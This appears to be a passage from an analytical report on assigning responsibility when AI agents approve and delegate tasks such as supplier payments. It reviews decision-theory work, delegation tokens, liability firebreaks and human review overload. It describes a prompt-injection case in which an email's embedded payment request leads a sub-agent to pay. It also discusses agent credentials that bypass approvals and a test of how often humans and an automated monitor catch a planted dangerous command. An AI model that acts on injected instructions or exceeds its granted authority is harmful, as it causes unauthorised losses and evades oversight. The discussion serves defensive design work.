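A common design sends a case to a person only if two agents disagree. Naumov and Tao analyse a version of it in which a Senate has two members and a vice president breaks ties. The vice president is responsible after a tie, but nobody is responsible when the two senators agree. Likewise, if both agents approve the forged invoice, nobody is responsible for the payment, even if the agents vote in turn. The person who handles disagreements has no power over cases in which both agents make the same mistake.

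In another of their examples, a dean may decide a question or pass it to a committee of three. No committee member is ever individually responsible, because none can force a majority. The dean is responsible for every result, including the committee's, because she could have decided differently herself. A manager who can approve, refuse or delegate each payment would be in the same position. The rule then has no gap, but only because it makes her responsible for decisions whose details she may never have seen.

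The theorem applies only when there are two possible outcomes. If the parties can also put a payment on hold, a rule can be gap-free without a dictator, because one party may be able to prevent each outcome without being able to guarantee any. The theorem also assumes that both outcomes need a responsible party. Jiang and Naumov require one only for outcomes that break a stated constraint, and they find many gap-free rules that are not dictatorships. If the company cares only about wrongful payments, for instance, requiring both approvals leaves no gap.

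### When a party cannot see everything

A party may have a winning move without knowing which move it is. In Naumov and Tao's example, Alice and Bob draw straws. Alice hides which straw is short and Bob picks one. His other choice would certainly have given the other result, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for not making it. Naumov and Tao therefore hold a party responsible only if a single strategy would have worked at all the points the party cannot tell apart. They also cover parties that forget, such as a jury told to ignore evidence.

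With hidden information, gap-free rules no longer correspond exactly to dictatorships. A rule is gap-free if every path contains an agent who knows how to force either outcome, but some gap-free rules don't meet that condition. Naumov and Tao prove only that, in every gap-free rule, each path contains an agent who knows how to force one outcome and has a strategy for forcing the other, perhaps without knowing it. Some rules meet this weaker condition and still have a gap. An auditor therefore has to check each leaf instead of just looking for a dictator.

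In the supplier payment example, suppose a single approver has the final say but cannot distinguish a forged invoice from a genuine one. On a tree that ignores this limitation, the approver is responsible for every wrong result. Once the auditor groups the two cases together, neither approving nor refusing avoids error in both, so the approver is responsible for neither error. If the approver can also telephone the supplier and the call reliably exposes a forgery, calling and then acting on the answer avoids error in both cases, and the approver is responsible again. The company can therefore close this gap by adding a source of information, without changing who decides.

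### Several responsible parties and the order of decisions

Jiang and Naumov treat responsibility diffusion as a fault of the decision rule. A rule that requires both approvals has this fault when a payment is wrongful.

Changing the order of decisions can remove a responsibility gap but create diffusion, where more than one agent is responsible. In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in the same colour. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose independently and appear in three different colours, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, both men could have matched her, so both are responsible for a failure. If the two men choose first and Ann last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure. A company could likewise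 give the last move to the one party that can correct what the others did.

Reordering cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, because each party keeps the strategy it had. It also cannot always remove a gap. The clemency rule, for example, leaves one whichever body goes first.

Large rules are also hard to check. With 20 parties that each say yes or no, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and each further party doubles the number. A formula can describe such a rule compactly, but checking the formula is still hard in general. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether a rule is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete, and deciding whether it is gap-free is Π₃-complete. Most computer scientists expect that no efficient general method exists for either problem. Checking for both properties together is Π₂-complete, which is easier than checking for gaps alone. These results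 concern the worst case, and a company with three or four approvers can check its rule by drawing the whole tree.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

If nobody is responsible for an outcome, somebody may still be responsible for that gap. Shi and Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. A party is second-order responsible if it could have ensured that the decision never ended in the gap. For example, if one approval is enough to pay an invoice and A approves a forged one, A is second-order responsible, because B would have been responsible for any payment that followed A's refusal.

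Jiang and Naumov illustrate the idea with an academic conference. A reviewer who ignores an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If nobody assigned the paper, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair is ill and has no replacement, there is a second-order gap, and the next step is to ask who should have appointed a replacement. An auditor can trace an approval process the same way, from the missing approver to the person who should have assigned one.

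The case of Barry Beach, which involves three parties, shows why second-order responsibility can matter. Beach was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana, and the clemency board had made clear that it would refuse his petition. In December 2014, legislators introduced a bill to let the governor decide without the board. Shi adds the legislature to the tree as the party that moves first. If it rejects the bill and the board then refuses clemency, nobody is responsible in either of Shi's two senses. The board no longer counts as having seen to the refusal, because the legislature could have taken away its veto. But both are responsible for the gap. The legislature could have passed the bill, which would have left the governor responsible whichever way he decided, and the board could have sent the decision to the governor. The Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the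 governor freed Beach that November.

The example also shows a weakness in the definition. The board refuses in the same way with or without the bill, yet it stops being responsible for the refusal because a third party had an option and did not use it. An auditor who adds a senior manager to the tree may unintentionally clear an approver for the same reason.

Responsibility of a high enough order always exists if the wrong outcome was avoidable. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties each act once in a fixed order, the gap of order n is empty. However, the order does not measure blame. If three factories each hold enough pollutant to kill the fish on their own and the first one dumps it, that factory is only third-order responsible. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes the gap also becomes harder as d grows. A company gains more from naming a responsible party directly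 than from proving that one exists at the fifth order.

### Peer oversight

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat having several responsible parties as a safeguard. They say that a rule ensures k-oversight if at least k parties are responsible for every harmful outcome. One-oversight means that the rule has no responsibility gap for harmful outcomes.

In the first example, three factories stand between three lakes, and each must dump its pollutant into one of the two lakes beside it. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. If the factories choose in turn, six of the eight possible results are harmful, and the third factory is responsible for only two of those. No factory is responsible for the other four, so they are in the gap. If one company controls the second and third factories, the gap disappears, because the company can always direct their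 loads to the two lakes that the first factory left clean. Controlling the first and second factories would not close the gap, since the third could still choose the wrong lake.

The same change works for the payment rule in which either approval is enough. If one agent makes both decisions, it can refuse both times, so it is responsible for every wrongful payment. The company loses no protection against forged invoices, because under that rule the second approver could never stop a payment the first had approved.

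A second example has six factories, and a lake's fish die only if all four neighbouring factories dump into it. A single agent that directs all six is responsible for any harm. If three agents direct two factories each, in a suitable arrangement, two of them are responsible for each harm. Two agents can achieve the same result if one directs the first three factories and the other directs the last three. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that whenever some division of control ensures k-oversight, a division among only k agents does too.

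The method for dividing decision points among k agents so that each can block harm alone starts by giving each point a number. Points from which harm is unavoidable get zero. Every other point gets the smallest number of bad moves that would make harm unavoidable from there. A single move can lower the number by at most one, and there is always a move that doesn't lower it. If the starting number is at least k, the designer gives the points numbered 1 to the first agent, 2 to the second, and so on up to k. Each agent can then block harm alone by never making a move that lowers the number from its own points. If the starting number is below k, no division will work. The calculation is efficient and also handles processes that loop back, such as a payment that returns for correction.

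Mohsen and Naumov argue that two-oversight defends against one rogue agent, because the other can still prevent the harm. The other agent does have that ability, but if the company runs two copies of the same model and shows both the same forged invoice, they may make the same mistake. The proof shows how many parties have the power to stop a harm, but not how likely they are to use it. It also covers only the harms on the designer's list, so a rule with strong oversight of wrongful payments can still leave wrongful refusals without a responsible agent.

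This proposal is consistent with the view that diffusion of responsibility is a fault, unless everyone who can stop a payment must also answer for it. A company can give two agents the power to stop a payment and make one named person accountable for the result.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much broader claim. They argue that, above a certain level of autonomy, no division of responsibility among individuals can be legitimate, and that audits and oversight boards cannot change this. Their model gives each party a share of responsibility, and a legitimate division must satisfy four axioms:

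- Attributability: a party has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: a party's share is no larger than the probability with which it could predict the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to one.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that contain both people and agents. The supplier payment has one if the risk agent advises the manager and then learns from her decisions. For each agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by a measure, from zero to one, of how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. L is the lowest of these products. They argue that some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, and that no member can predict these outcomes with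 a probability above 1 − L. In a loop of n members, the shares can then total at most n(1 − L). If L is greater than 1 − 1/n, that total is below one, and the axioms contradict each other.

For the loop of manager and risk agent, n is two and the threshold is 0.5. If L were 0.64, each could bear at most 36% of the responsibility, and the remaining 28% would belong to nobody. If information flows only one way, from agents to the people who review their work, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply.

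The arithmetic follows from the axioms, but the axioms fit real deployments poorly. The weakest is foreseeability, which limits each party's share of responsibility to the probability it gave the outcome. If the manager and the agent each put the chance of fraud at one in a thousand, their shares can total only 0.002, even if the agent does exactly what the manager wants. The same limit would excuse a driver who races through a red light, because a collision was unlikely. The paper's proof that a legitimate division exists below the threshold assumes that these limits add up to at least one. For rare outcomes they often do not, so a system below the threshold may still be unable to satisfy the axioms.

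Completeness is also doubtful, since it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. That doctrine counts against the axiom, because the defendants' shares would total more than one. They also consider a weaker version, in which the shares need only total some fraction of one, but this lowers the threshold without removing it.

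The proof also requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect, and the argument that one always exists seems to leave out inputs from outside. In the payment system, a planning agent supplies the invoices and an engineer can disconnect the risk agent. If either can affect the outcome, attributability no longer excludes them. The model also assumes that the connections between parties stay fixed during the analysis, but an orchestrator may create new agents as it works.

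The claim about transparency depends on how Tibebu and Shemtaga define autonomy. If an agent shares more of its reasoning with its supervisor, its beliefs count as less independent and L falls. They classify this as a reduction in autonomy, so by definition transparency cannot help while autonomy stays the same. A company that improves its explanations may still end up below the threshold.

Their evidence does not address these objections. They tested the theorem on 3,000 synthetic systems with random values and found no exceptions, but they calculated the unallocated share with the formula from the proof. They acknowledge that the experiments check internal consistency and do not show that the model fits deployed systems. The figures in their hospital and trading-firm examples are illustrative.

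The theorem covers only how blame is divided by contribution and foresight, so a company can still make the head of accounts answer for every payment. The paper is useful for an audit because it considers feedback loops between people and agents, in which each party's behaviour depends on the other's earlier behaviour. An auditor should list these loops and check who can interrupt them.

### What the tree leaves out

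Counterfactual responsibility can be too strict, as with the three reviewers who answered at the same time. Mohsen and Naumov give a starker example: three people all vote to kill a cat when two votes would be enough. Under the test, nobody is responsible, although most people would blame all three, and Braham and van Hees's avoidance condition would not excuse them. Frankfurt also constructed cases in which the principle of alternative possibilities fails. A gap in the tree is therefore a reason to change a rule or name an owner, but it does not prove that nobody is to blame.

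The test can also select someone who did nothing wrong. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a driver brakes at a yellow light and the lorry behind cannot stop in time. The driver is the only party counterfactually responsible, because driving on would have avoided the collision, but he was trying to obey the law. The tree contains only options and outcomes, so the auditor has to compare each result with the party's duties. For example, an approver whose job is to check amounts will appear as responsible for a payment to a false account if she could have refused it.

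The tree also leaves out intention. An employee who knowingly helps a forger makes the same choices, and reaches the same leaf, as one whom the forger deceives. Shi defends judging parties by their abilities and actions, since their plans may be impossible to observe and a plan alone is not a guilty act. That is reasonable for checking a design, but investigators of a loss also have to establish what people meant to do. Grouping the points that a party cannot distinguish shows what information the party had available, but not whether a person with hundreds of approvals to read could take it in.

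The most serious difficulty with agents built on language models is listing their options. The definitions require every action available at every point, but an agent that can write code or message other agents has more actions than anyone can list. The auditor should therefore draw the tree from the permissions the system enforces rather than from the workflow diagram, which contains only the actions the designers intended.

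Leaving one option out of the diagram can reverse the result. Suppose the company requires approval from both A and B, but the payment agent holds bank credentials that work without those approvals. The diagram shows A and B as responsible for every wrongful payment, but in the real system neither can prevent one, because the payment agent can pay after any refusal. If the payment agent can also withhold any payment, it is a dictator on every path, and the rule is formally gap-free with a program as the only responsible party.

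## Naming owners when agents delegate to other agents

A decision tree may show that only a program could have prevented a wrong payment. The company still needs a human owner for the payment, and that person becomes harder to identify as agents delegate to one another. Suppose the head of accounts lets an orchestrator pay approved invoices. The orchestrator assigns the €18,400 invoice to a payment agent, which uses an outside vendor's transfer agent. If the transfer agent pays the wrong account, an investigator has to trace the transfer back through three delegations to reach a person who authorised the task.

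### Four steps for keeping an owner attached

The company takes the first step before any agent starts work, and the other three at every delegation.

1. Name the owner. Choose a person, or a role with a current holder, who must answer for the whole task. Give the owner the power to stop it, and name a deputy.
2. Bound the authority. State what the recipient may do, to which account, for how much, until when, and whether it may delegate further. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, call such a document an authorization envelope.
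3. Bind each further delegation to the one before it. The new delegation carries the identifier of the earlier one and grants no authority that the earlier one lacked.
4. State who answers if the recipient fails, and to whom.

For the supplier payment, the result could look like this:

| Delegation | Authority granted | Bound to | Who answers if the recipient fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of accounts to orchestrator | Pay approved invoices of up to €20,000 this week, with at most two further delegations | The company's payment rules | The head of accounts, to the finance director |
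| Orchestrator to payment agent | Pay €18,400 once, to the account on the approved invoice, by Friday | The first delegation and the manager's approval | The payments manager, who owns the orchestrator, to the head of accounts |
| Payment agent to the vendor's transfer agent | Send this one bank instruction today, with no further delegation | The second delegation | The treasury manager, who owns the payment agent, to the payments manager |

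The last column follows a rule from Tomašev and colleagues. If A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, then A usually has no agreement with C. B therefore has to check C's work and answer to A for it, even when C is at fault, and can seek compensation from C afterwards. Since A, B and C may all be software, the company has to apply the rule to the people or organisations that own them. In the example, the treasury manager is accountable within the company for the vendor's mistake and then seeks compensation from the vendor.

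Tomašev and colleagues also recommend treating permission to delegate as separate from permission to act. An agent may be good at preparing bank instructions but poor at judging which outside agents to trust. It could then need an independent checker's approval before passing on any authority.

An auditor can test the arrangement in both directions. The auditor first starts from a bank transfer and follows the identifiers upwards, checking that each delegation stayed within the limits of the one before and that the chain ends with somebody who still holds the named role. The auditor then starts from the top, withdrawing the head of accounts' authority in a test system and checking that the vendor's agent can no longer send the instruction. The second test often matters most where the chain enters another organisation, because the vendor may not learn of the withdrawal in time.

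### How a chain breaks when every identity check succeeds

Authentication establishes which person, program or account sent a request, but not that anyone authorised the task behind it. A bank can recognise the payment agent's credential and still have no way to find out who wanted the payment. This is an attribution gap, in which the last service in the chain can authenticate the caller but nobody can trace the call to a task that a person authorised.

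Surapani and colleagues trace the gap to what they call the "transitive delegation problem". An orchestrator summarises the user's task and passes only part of the description to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. Each handover can lose context, such as the task's purpose or a restriction on it.

In one of their examples, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent holds a valid credential for payments, so the payment service carries out the request. The service has identified its caller correctly, but the user never authorised a payment.

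This case is also an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. An attribution gap can also occur without an attacker. If the orchestrator drops the task's identifier while paying a genuine invoice, the company cannot show who authorised the payment, even though the right supplier received the right amount.

The common credentials leave this gap. An API key, a secret string that a program sends with its requests, proves only that the caller has the string. A token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets software act for a user, can limit that software to sending email, for example, but ordinary OAuth permissions do not specify the task, the recipient or the chain of delegation. A workload identity identifies the running program that made the call. Surapani and colleagues conclude that none of these is sufficient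 alone and recommend combining them with a record of the delegation chain.

A credential can also outlast the authority behind it, for instance when the task ends or the user changes her instructions. Surapani and colleagues note that a call valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. A task therefore still needs an end date even if the credential has an expiry date.

### How many organisations can trace an agent's action to a person

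Survey evidence suggests that the gap is common. In Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), 28% of organisations reported that they can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, conducted the survey for Strata, which sells identity management software and so has a commercial interest in the problem. These self-assessments are weaker evidence than a test in which someone picks an action and tries to trace it.

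Sources also word the 28% figure differently. The trade article *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* describes it as the share of organisations that can reliably trace agents to "an initiating system or human". That would include an organisation that can trace a payment only to a scheduling program, even though it has not found an owner. If respondents understood the question this way, fewer than 28% can trace agents to a person.

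Other survey answers help explain the result. Strata Identity reports that 44% of respondents authenticate agents with static API keys and 35% use shared service accounts. If several agents use one account, the credential does not show which agent acted, let alone for whom. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also found that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass a compliance audit of agents' behaviour or access.

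A separate survey commissioned by the security company Aembit supports the same conclusion. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell human activity from agent activity. In those organisations, a log entry under an employee's name does not prove that the employee took the recorded action.

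### Signed delegation tokens

One remedy is a signed token that states the delegated authority and its limits, which the recipient presents with each request. South and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Surapani and colleagues, argue that delegation to agents should be authenticated, authorised and auditable. They also want software to translate permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can review.

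Tomašev and colleagues propose "delegation capability tokens", which adapt macaroons, an existing type of credential. Each holder can add restrictions before passing the token on. The head of accounts could issue a token for approved invoices of up to €20,000. The orchestrator would restrict it to one invoice and one account, and the payment agent to a single use today. A request to pay a different account would then fail even if the caller's identity was genuine. In the inbox example, the finance sub-agent would receive a read-only token, which it could not use to pay.

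The receiving service must interpret and enforce every restriction. If the bank's interface has no field for the invoice number, the company has to check the number before the instruction reaches the bank. A token also cannot clarify a vague instruction, so somebody has to decide whether "pay the usual suppliers" covers a supplier last used two years ago.

A token supports the second and third steps of the procedure, but the company has to supply the first and fourth. Surapani and colleagues describe such agent-specific tokens as early proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues present theirs as an illustration.

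### Stopping points for liability

As a delegation chain grows, the original user can no longer reasonably check every sub-agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance by contract at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

Suppose the company puts a firebreak before the vendor's transfer agent. Under the first option, the vendor agrees to cover any loss from the transfer, including losses caused by its subcontractors. Under the second, the payment agent stops until the head of accounts has seen its choice of vendor and approved the delegation.

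A software agent can accept liability quickly, but it has no money and cannot be punished, so an organisation has to guarantee its promise. Even a vendor that repays the whole €18,400 may be unable to explain what went wrong. The company should require an explanation as well as compensation, and keep an internal owner for the payment.

Stopping returns the decision to a person but delays it. If requests come too often, the person may start approving them without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this fatigue, and about adding people to a chain merely to absorb blame for outcomes they cannot control. If nobody answers a request, the payment stays approved but is never executed, so each firebreak needs a deadline and a deputy.

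The proposal recommends stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to reverse. For the supplier payment, a sensible place for one is where the task leaves the company or just before money leaves its account. An internal agent that only drafts the instruction probably doesn't need one. The proposal doesn't include measurements of how many stops people can handle, so the company would have to find out in a trial.

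### A signed obligation for each delegated task

An agent can have permission to act and still fail to fulfil its task. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has authority to book a flight and books one to the wrong airport. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan work at the company Evolutionairy AI, and RAILS is their protocol for deciding whether an agent met its obligation and what should happen to the money. It separates six questions: whether the agent had permission, what it did, whether this fulfilled the obligation, who or what caused any failure, what the loss was, and how to settle it.

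The starting point is an "Obligation Object", a signed document that software can check. It names the parties and the task, lists required and prohibited actions, and sets out how to judge success. It also specifies what evidence the parties must supply and the weakest kind that can support a settlement.

A company that required a new obligation at each sub-delegation could compare the obligations after a failure. Suppose the obligation between the orchestrator and the payment agent contains the supplier's real account number, but the one between the payment agent and the vendor contains a different number. The vendor's agent may have done what its obligation required. The payment agent introduced the error when it wrote the second obligation, so the treasury manager has to explain it. A chain of tokens that listed only permissions and amounts would not show where the account number changed.

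Each new obligation has to refer to the one above it, or the company will have two valid contracts and no proof that they concern the same payment. Somebody also has to write acceptance criteria that match what the company wants. The criterion "the bank accepted the instruction" is easy to check, but a payment to a fraudster would meet it.

The protocol's main guarantee is that no settlement with financial consequences rests on evidence below the agreed minimum. Readers can check this against the protocol's rules. The guarantee does not establish how often verifiers are right, and weak evidence will pass if the parties set the minimum too low.

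### Recorded relations between agents

The accountability pattern, which Martin Fowler described in 1996 for business software, stores each responsibility as a record that links two parties. The commissioner assigns or oversees the work, and the responsible party has to do it. The pattern keeps general rules about which kinds of party may have which relations separate from these records.

In *An Accountability-Based Architectural Tactic for Agent Cooperation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Becattini, Verdecchia and Vicario apply this pattern to agents. Before creating a relation between two agents, their system checks that both are of permitted types and that the duties have the right form. It then stores the commissioner, the responsible agent, and the relation's type, dates and duties, and adds an entry to the audit record. The duties can be measurable, such as having automated tests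 cover a minimum share of the code.

The design was tested in one case study with agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An architect agent supervised a developer agent, and the team then had to add a second developer agent for a different programming framework. The relation required both developers to reach 85% test coverage. Adding the agent meant changing three code modules in the ordinary design. In the new design, it took 36 lines of configuration and no changes to the code that coordinates the agents.

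The comparison shows that the approach can make a small team of agents easier to reconfigure. The saving in code is less certain because the length of the ordinary design, more than 200 lines, is an estimate. It is roughly ten times the length of the sample code. Becattini and colleagues built both versions on their own earlier system and used only two or three agents. They did not introduce a failure to test whether investigators could trace it to the responsible party.

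Both parties to each relation are agents, so the chain can end at the architect agent without reaching a person. Fowler designed the original pattern for organisations, so a company can fix this by adding people to the register. For example, it would record the payments manager as commissioner of the orchestrator and the head of accounts as commissioner of the payments manager.

| Remedy | Names a human owner | Bounds authority | Binds each delegation to the last | States who answers | Basis |
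|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation tokens | Only if the first token identifies a person | Yes | Yes, if each token derives from the one before | No | Early proposals |
| Liability firebreaks | Yes, if the agent stops and asks | When the person renews the authority | Needs a separate record | Yes | Proposal |
| Signed obligations | If the parties include one | Yes | If each refers to the one above | Yes, through a finding of fault | Protocol specification |
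| Recorded relations | Only if the company adds people | Through each agent's type and duties | Through the chain of commissioners | Yes, between agents | One case study, which measured reconfiguration |

A company could combine these remedies: record owners in a register of relations, enforce limits with tokens, and write separate obligations for work that goes to a vendor. A small company whose agents never delegate outside its own systems may need only the register and the tokens.

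### Whether accountability can be divided into weights

In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) instead proposes calculating each agent's share of accountability. Every delegation has a degree between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of decision authority that passes to the recipient. At 0 the recipient only makes recommendations, and at 1 it acts without review.

An agent's weight is the product of the degrees of all the delegations leading to it, multiplied by one minus the degree it passes on. The last agent passes nothing on, so it keeps the whole product. If a manager delegates to the orchestrator with degree 0.8, and the orchestrator delegates to the payment agent with degree 0.5, the orchestrator's weight is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 and the payment agent's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

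- Orchestrator: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4
- Payment agent: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

In Lemma 3.6, Sun claims that the weights of the listed agents add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.8. The error is general. Each weight except the last is the difference between one product and the next, so the sum reduces to the first degree, not to 1 as the proof has it. The missing 0.2 is the authority that the manager kept, so adding the manager to the list brings the total to 1. Without the manager, the lemma holds only if the first delegation transfers all authority.

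Proposition 4.8 also sets a ceiling on the weight of any one agent. If the highest degree in a chain of k delegations is m, the ceiling is 1 − (1 − m)^k. In the example this is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and both agents are well below it. However, the proof contains a false step, which would limit the orchestrator's weight to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16, when the actual weight is 0.4. The ceiling still holds because no listed agent can have a weight above the first degree, which is never higher than m. This gives a simpler and lower ceiling, which is 0.8 in the example.

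Including the first delegator makes the lemma true but can violate the ceiling. If both degrees are 0.1, the manager keeps 0.9, while the ceiling is 0.19. Sun plans to check the ceiling on 10,000 random chains and would treat any violation as evidence of a flaw in the proof. If the check includes only the listed agents, it will find no violation, so it cannot reveal the false step. Adding up the weights in a single chain would have exposed the error in the lemma.

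Even when calculated correctly, the weights describe how a design distributes authority, not who is responsible for an outcome. They stay at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 whether the orchestrator supplied a false account number or the payment agent changed a correct one. Sun suggests that investigators can use the weights after an incident to find the agent with the largest share of responsibility. Here the orchestrator and the payment agent tie, so investigators would still have to establish which one introduced the wrong number.

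Under these weights, people can also reduce their accountability by giving up control. If the manager and the orchestrator both delegate with degree 1, their weights are zero and the payment agent has all the accountability. But the manager may have chosen an unreliable orchestrator, and the orchestrator may have ignored a warning about the payment agent. Under Tomašev and colleagues' rule, both would still answer for the work they delegated. The weights also depend on responsibility being a fixed quantity to divide. The completeness axiom in *The Accountability Horizon* rests on the same doubtful assumption.

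The degrees are hard to measure. For values between 0 and 1, Sun's method blends the agent's action with a standard one. This is possible for an investment portfolio, where a program can average two sets of holdings, but not for a bank instruction, because two account numbers can't be meaningfully blended. A company could still use rough degrees before launch to see which agents have the most freedom and need the closest checks.

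The first version of Sun's paper contains no experimental results. It proposes tests on hospital, stock-market and education data to measure safety, performance and how widely the weights spread across a chain. None of these tests would compare the weights with an independent judgement of who was responsible for a failure.

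## Checking whether the person who approves can understand the decision

A company can name an owner for every delegation and still make a payment that nobody understood. If the manager has two minutes to review the €18,400 invoice and relies on the risk agent's "no objection", the record of her approval looks the same as if she had read the invoice and called the supplier.

This is a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision has occurred but no party had both authority over it and capacity for it. *The Responsibility Vacuum*, by Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar, defines authority and capacity as follows.

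- Authority: the party has the formal right to trigger the decision, and the organisation recognises it as the decision-maker, whether or not it understands the decision.
- Capacity: in the time available, the party can work out what the decision was based on, how it came about and how it could be wrong, well enough to be responsible for it.

The same party must have both the authority to make the decision and the capacity to understand it. A fraud specialist who could have spotted the forged invoice doesn't fill the vacuum if she has no say over payments. A party has capacity if it could have understood the decision, even if it didn't. If a manager has the documents and enough time to read them but doesn't, there is no vacuum because she could have understood the payment, and an auditor should report carelessness instead.

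### Decision rate and review capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar explain the vacuum with two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and H is the number that a person can properly verify in that time. While G is at most H, the reviewer can examine every decision. Once G exceeds H, the reviewer has less time for each one. Above some multiple of H, which they call τ, approval becomes "ritual review", in which the signature no longer depends on understanding.

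Suppose a proper review of a payment takes 12 minutes. One person can then do 40 in an eight-hour day, so H is 40. If the agents submit 240 payments a day, G is six times H, and a single reviewer has only two minutes for each payment. Reviewing them all properly would take 48 hours of work a day, or six people reviewing for the full eight hours. If meetings and other duties leave each person six hours for reviews, H falls to 30 and the company needs eight people.

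A manager who averages two minutes per payment could skim all 240, or review 40 properly and approve the other 200 unread. Romanchuk and Bondar describe verification as failing suddenly and completely at τ, but a manager who takes the second option still verifies 40 payments. An auditor should therefore find out how the manager divides her time before deciding which payments the vacuum covers.

Overload can also be a reason to check less closely. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose tasks arrive at random, and finds that examining any one AI output causes more delay overall when the queue is long, because every other task has to wait. In this model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if review and later corrections together take less human time than doing the work by hand. For example, suppose a clerk can process an invoice in 14 minutes without AI. If a review takes 12 minutes and one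 payment in ten later needs 30 minutes of correction, the average is 15 minutes per invoice, so using the agents adds to the load.

### Whether more automated checks reduce inspection

Companies often add an automated check after discovering a wrong payment. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this widens the gap if reviewers are already overloaded. Reading a check's result takes a second, while reading an invoice takes minutes, so reviewers with a fixed amount of time rely on the results and stop routinely opening the original documents. They become less able to reconstruct a decision, and H itself falls.

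The argument is weaker for checks that save the reviewer work. Suppose a program now compares the account number with one that the supplier confirmed independently, which used to take the manager four of the 12 minutes she spent on each review. A review now takes eight minutes, and H rises to 60. A check that repeats what the planning agent reported saves her no time, since she would still have to verify the report. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that better tools can move the threshold, but hold that agents can always produce enough decisions to cross it again.

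Their paper is a conceptual argument with schematic examples and no measurements. They say it needs none because, for any fixed H, some G is too large. This is true, but a company can't learn from it whether its own reviewers have passed that point or whether its latest check helped them.

### A software company that doubled its output

The best data on review under a growing load come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

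| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using the tools, and compared this with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

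The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with people having a fixed capacity for close review and approving the rest less carefully.

Approval without comment doesn't prove that a reviewer failed to understand a change, because they may have read it carefully and had nothing to add. Some results suggest that AI-written changes get closer review. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The data can't settle the dispute about automated checks, because the review load and the number of automated reviews rose together.

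The quality measures were reassuring but coarse. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is also weak evidence of understanding, because it reflects the decisions of the reviewers whose attention is in doubt. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers can also approve good code without understanding it, so even a perfect record would not rule out a responsibility vacuum.

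### How often reviewers catch a known error

Planting an error gives a more direct measurement, because whoever plants it knows what the reviewer should find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest such test of agent approvals, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. In each session, the test replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

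An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it had allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic published the result to support making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison favoring the check. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start.

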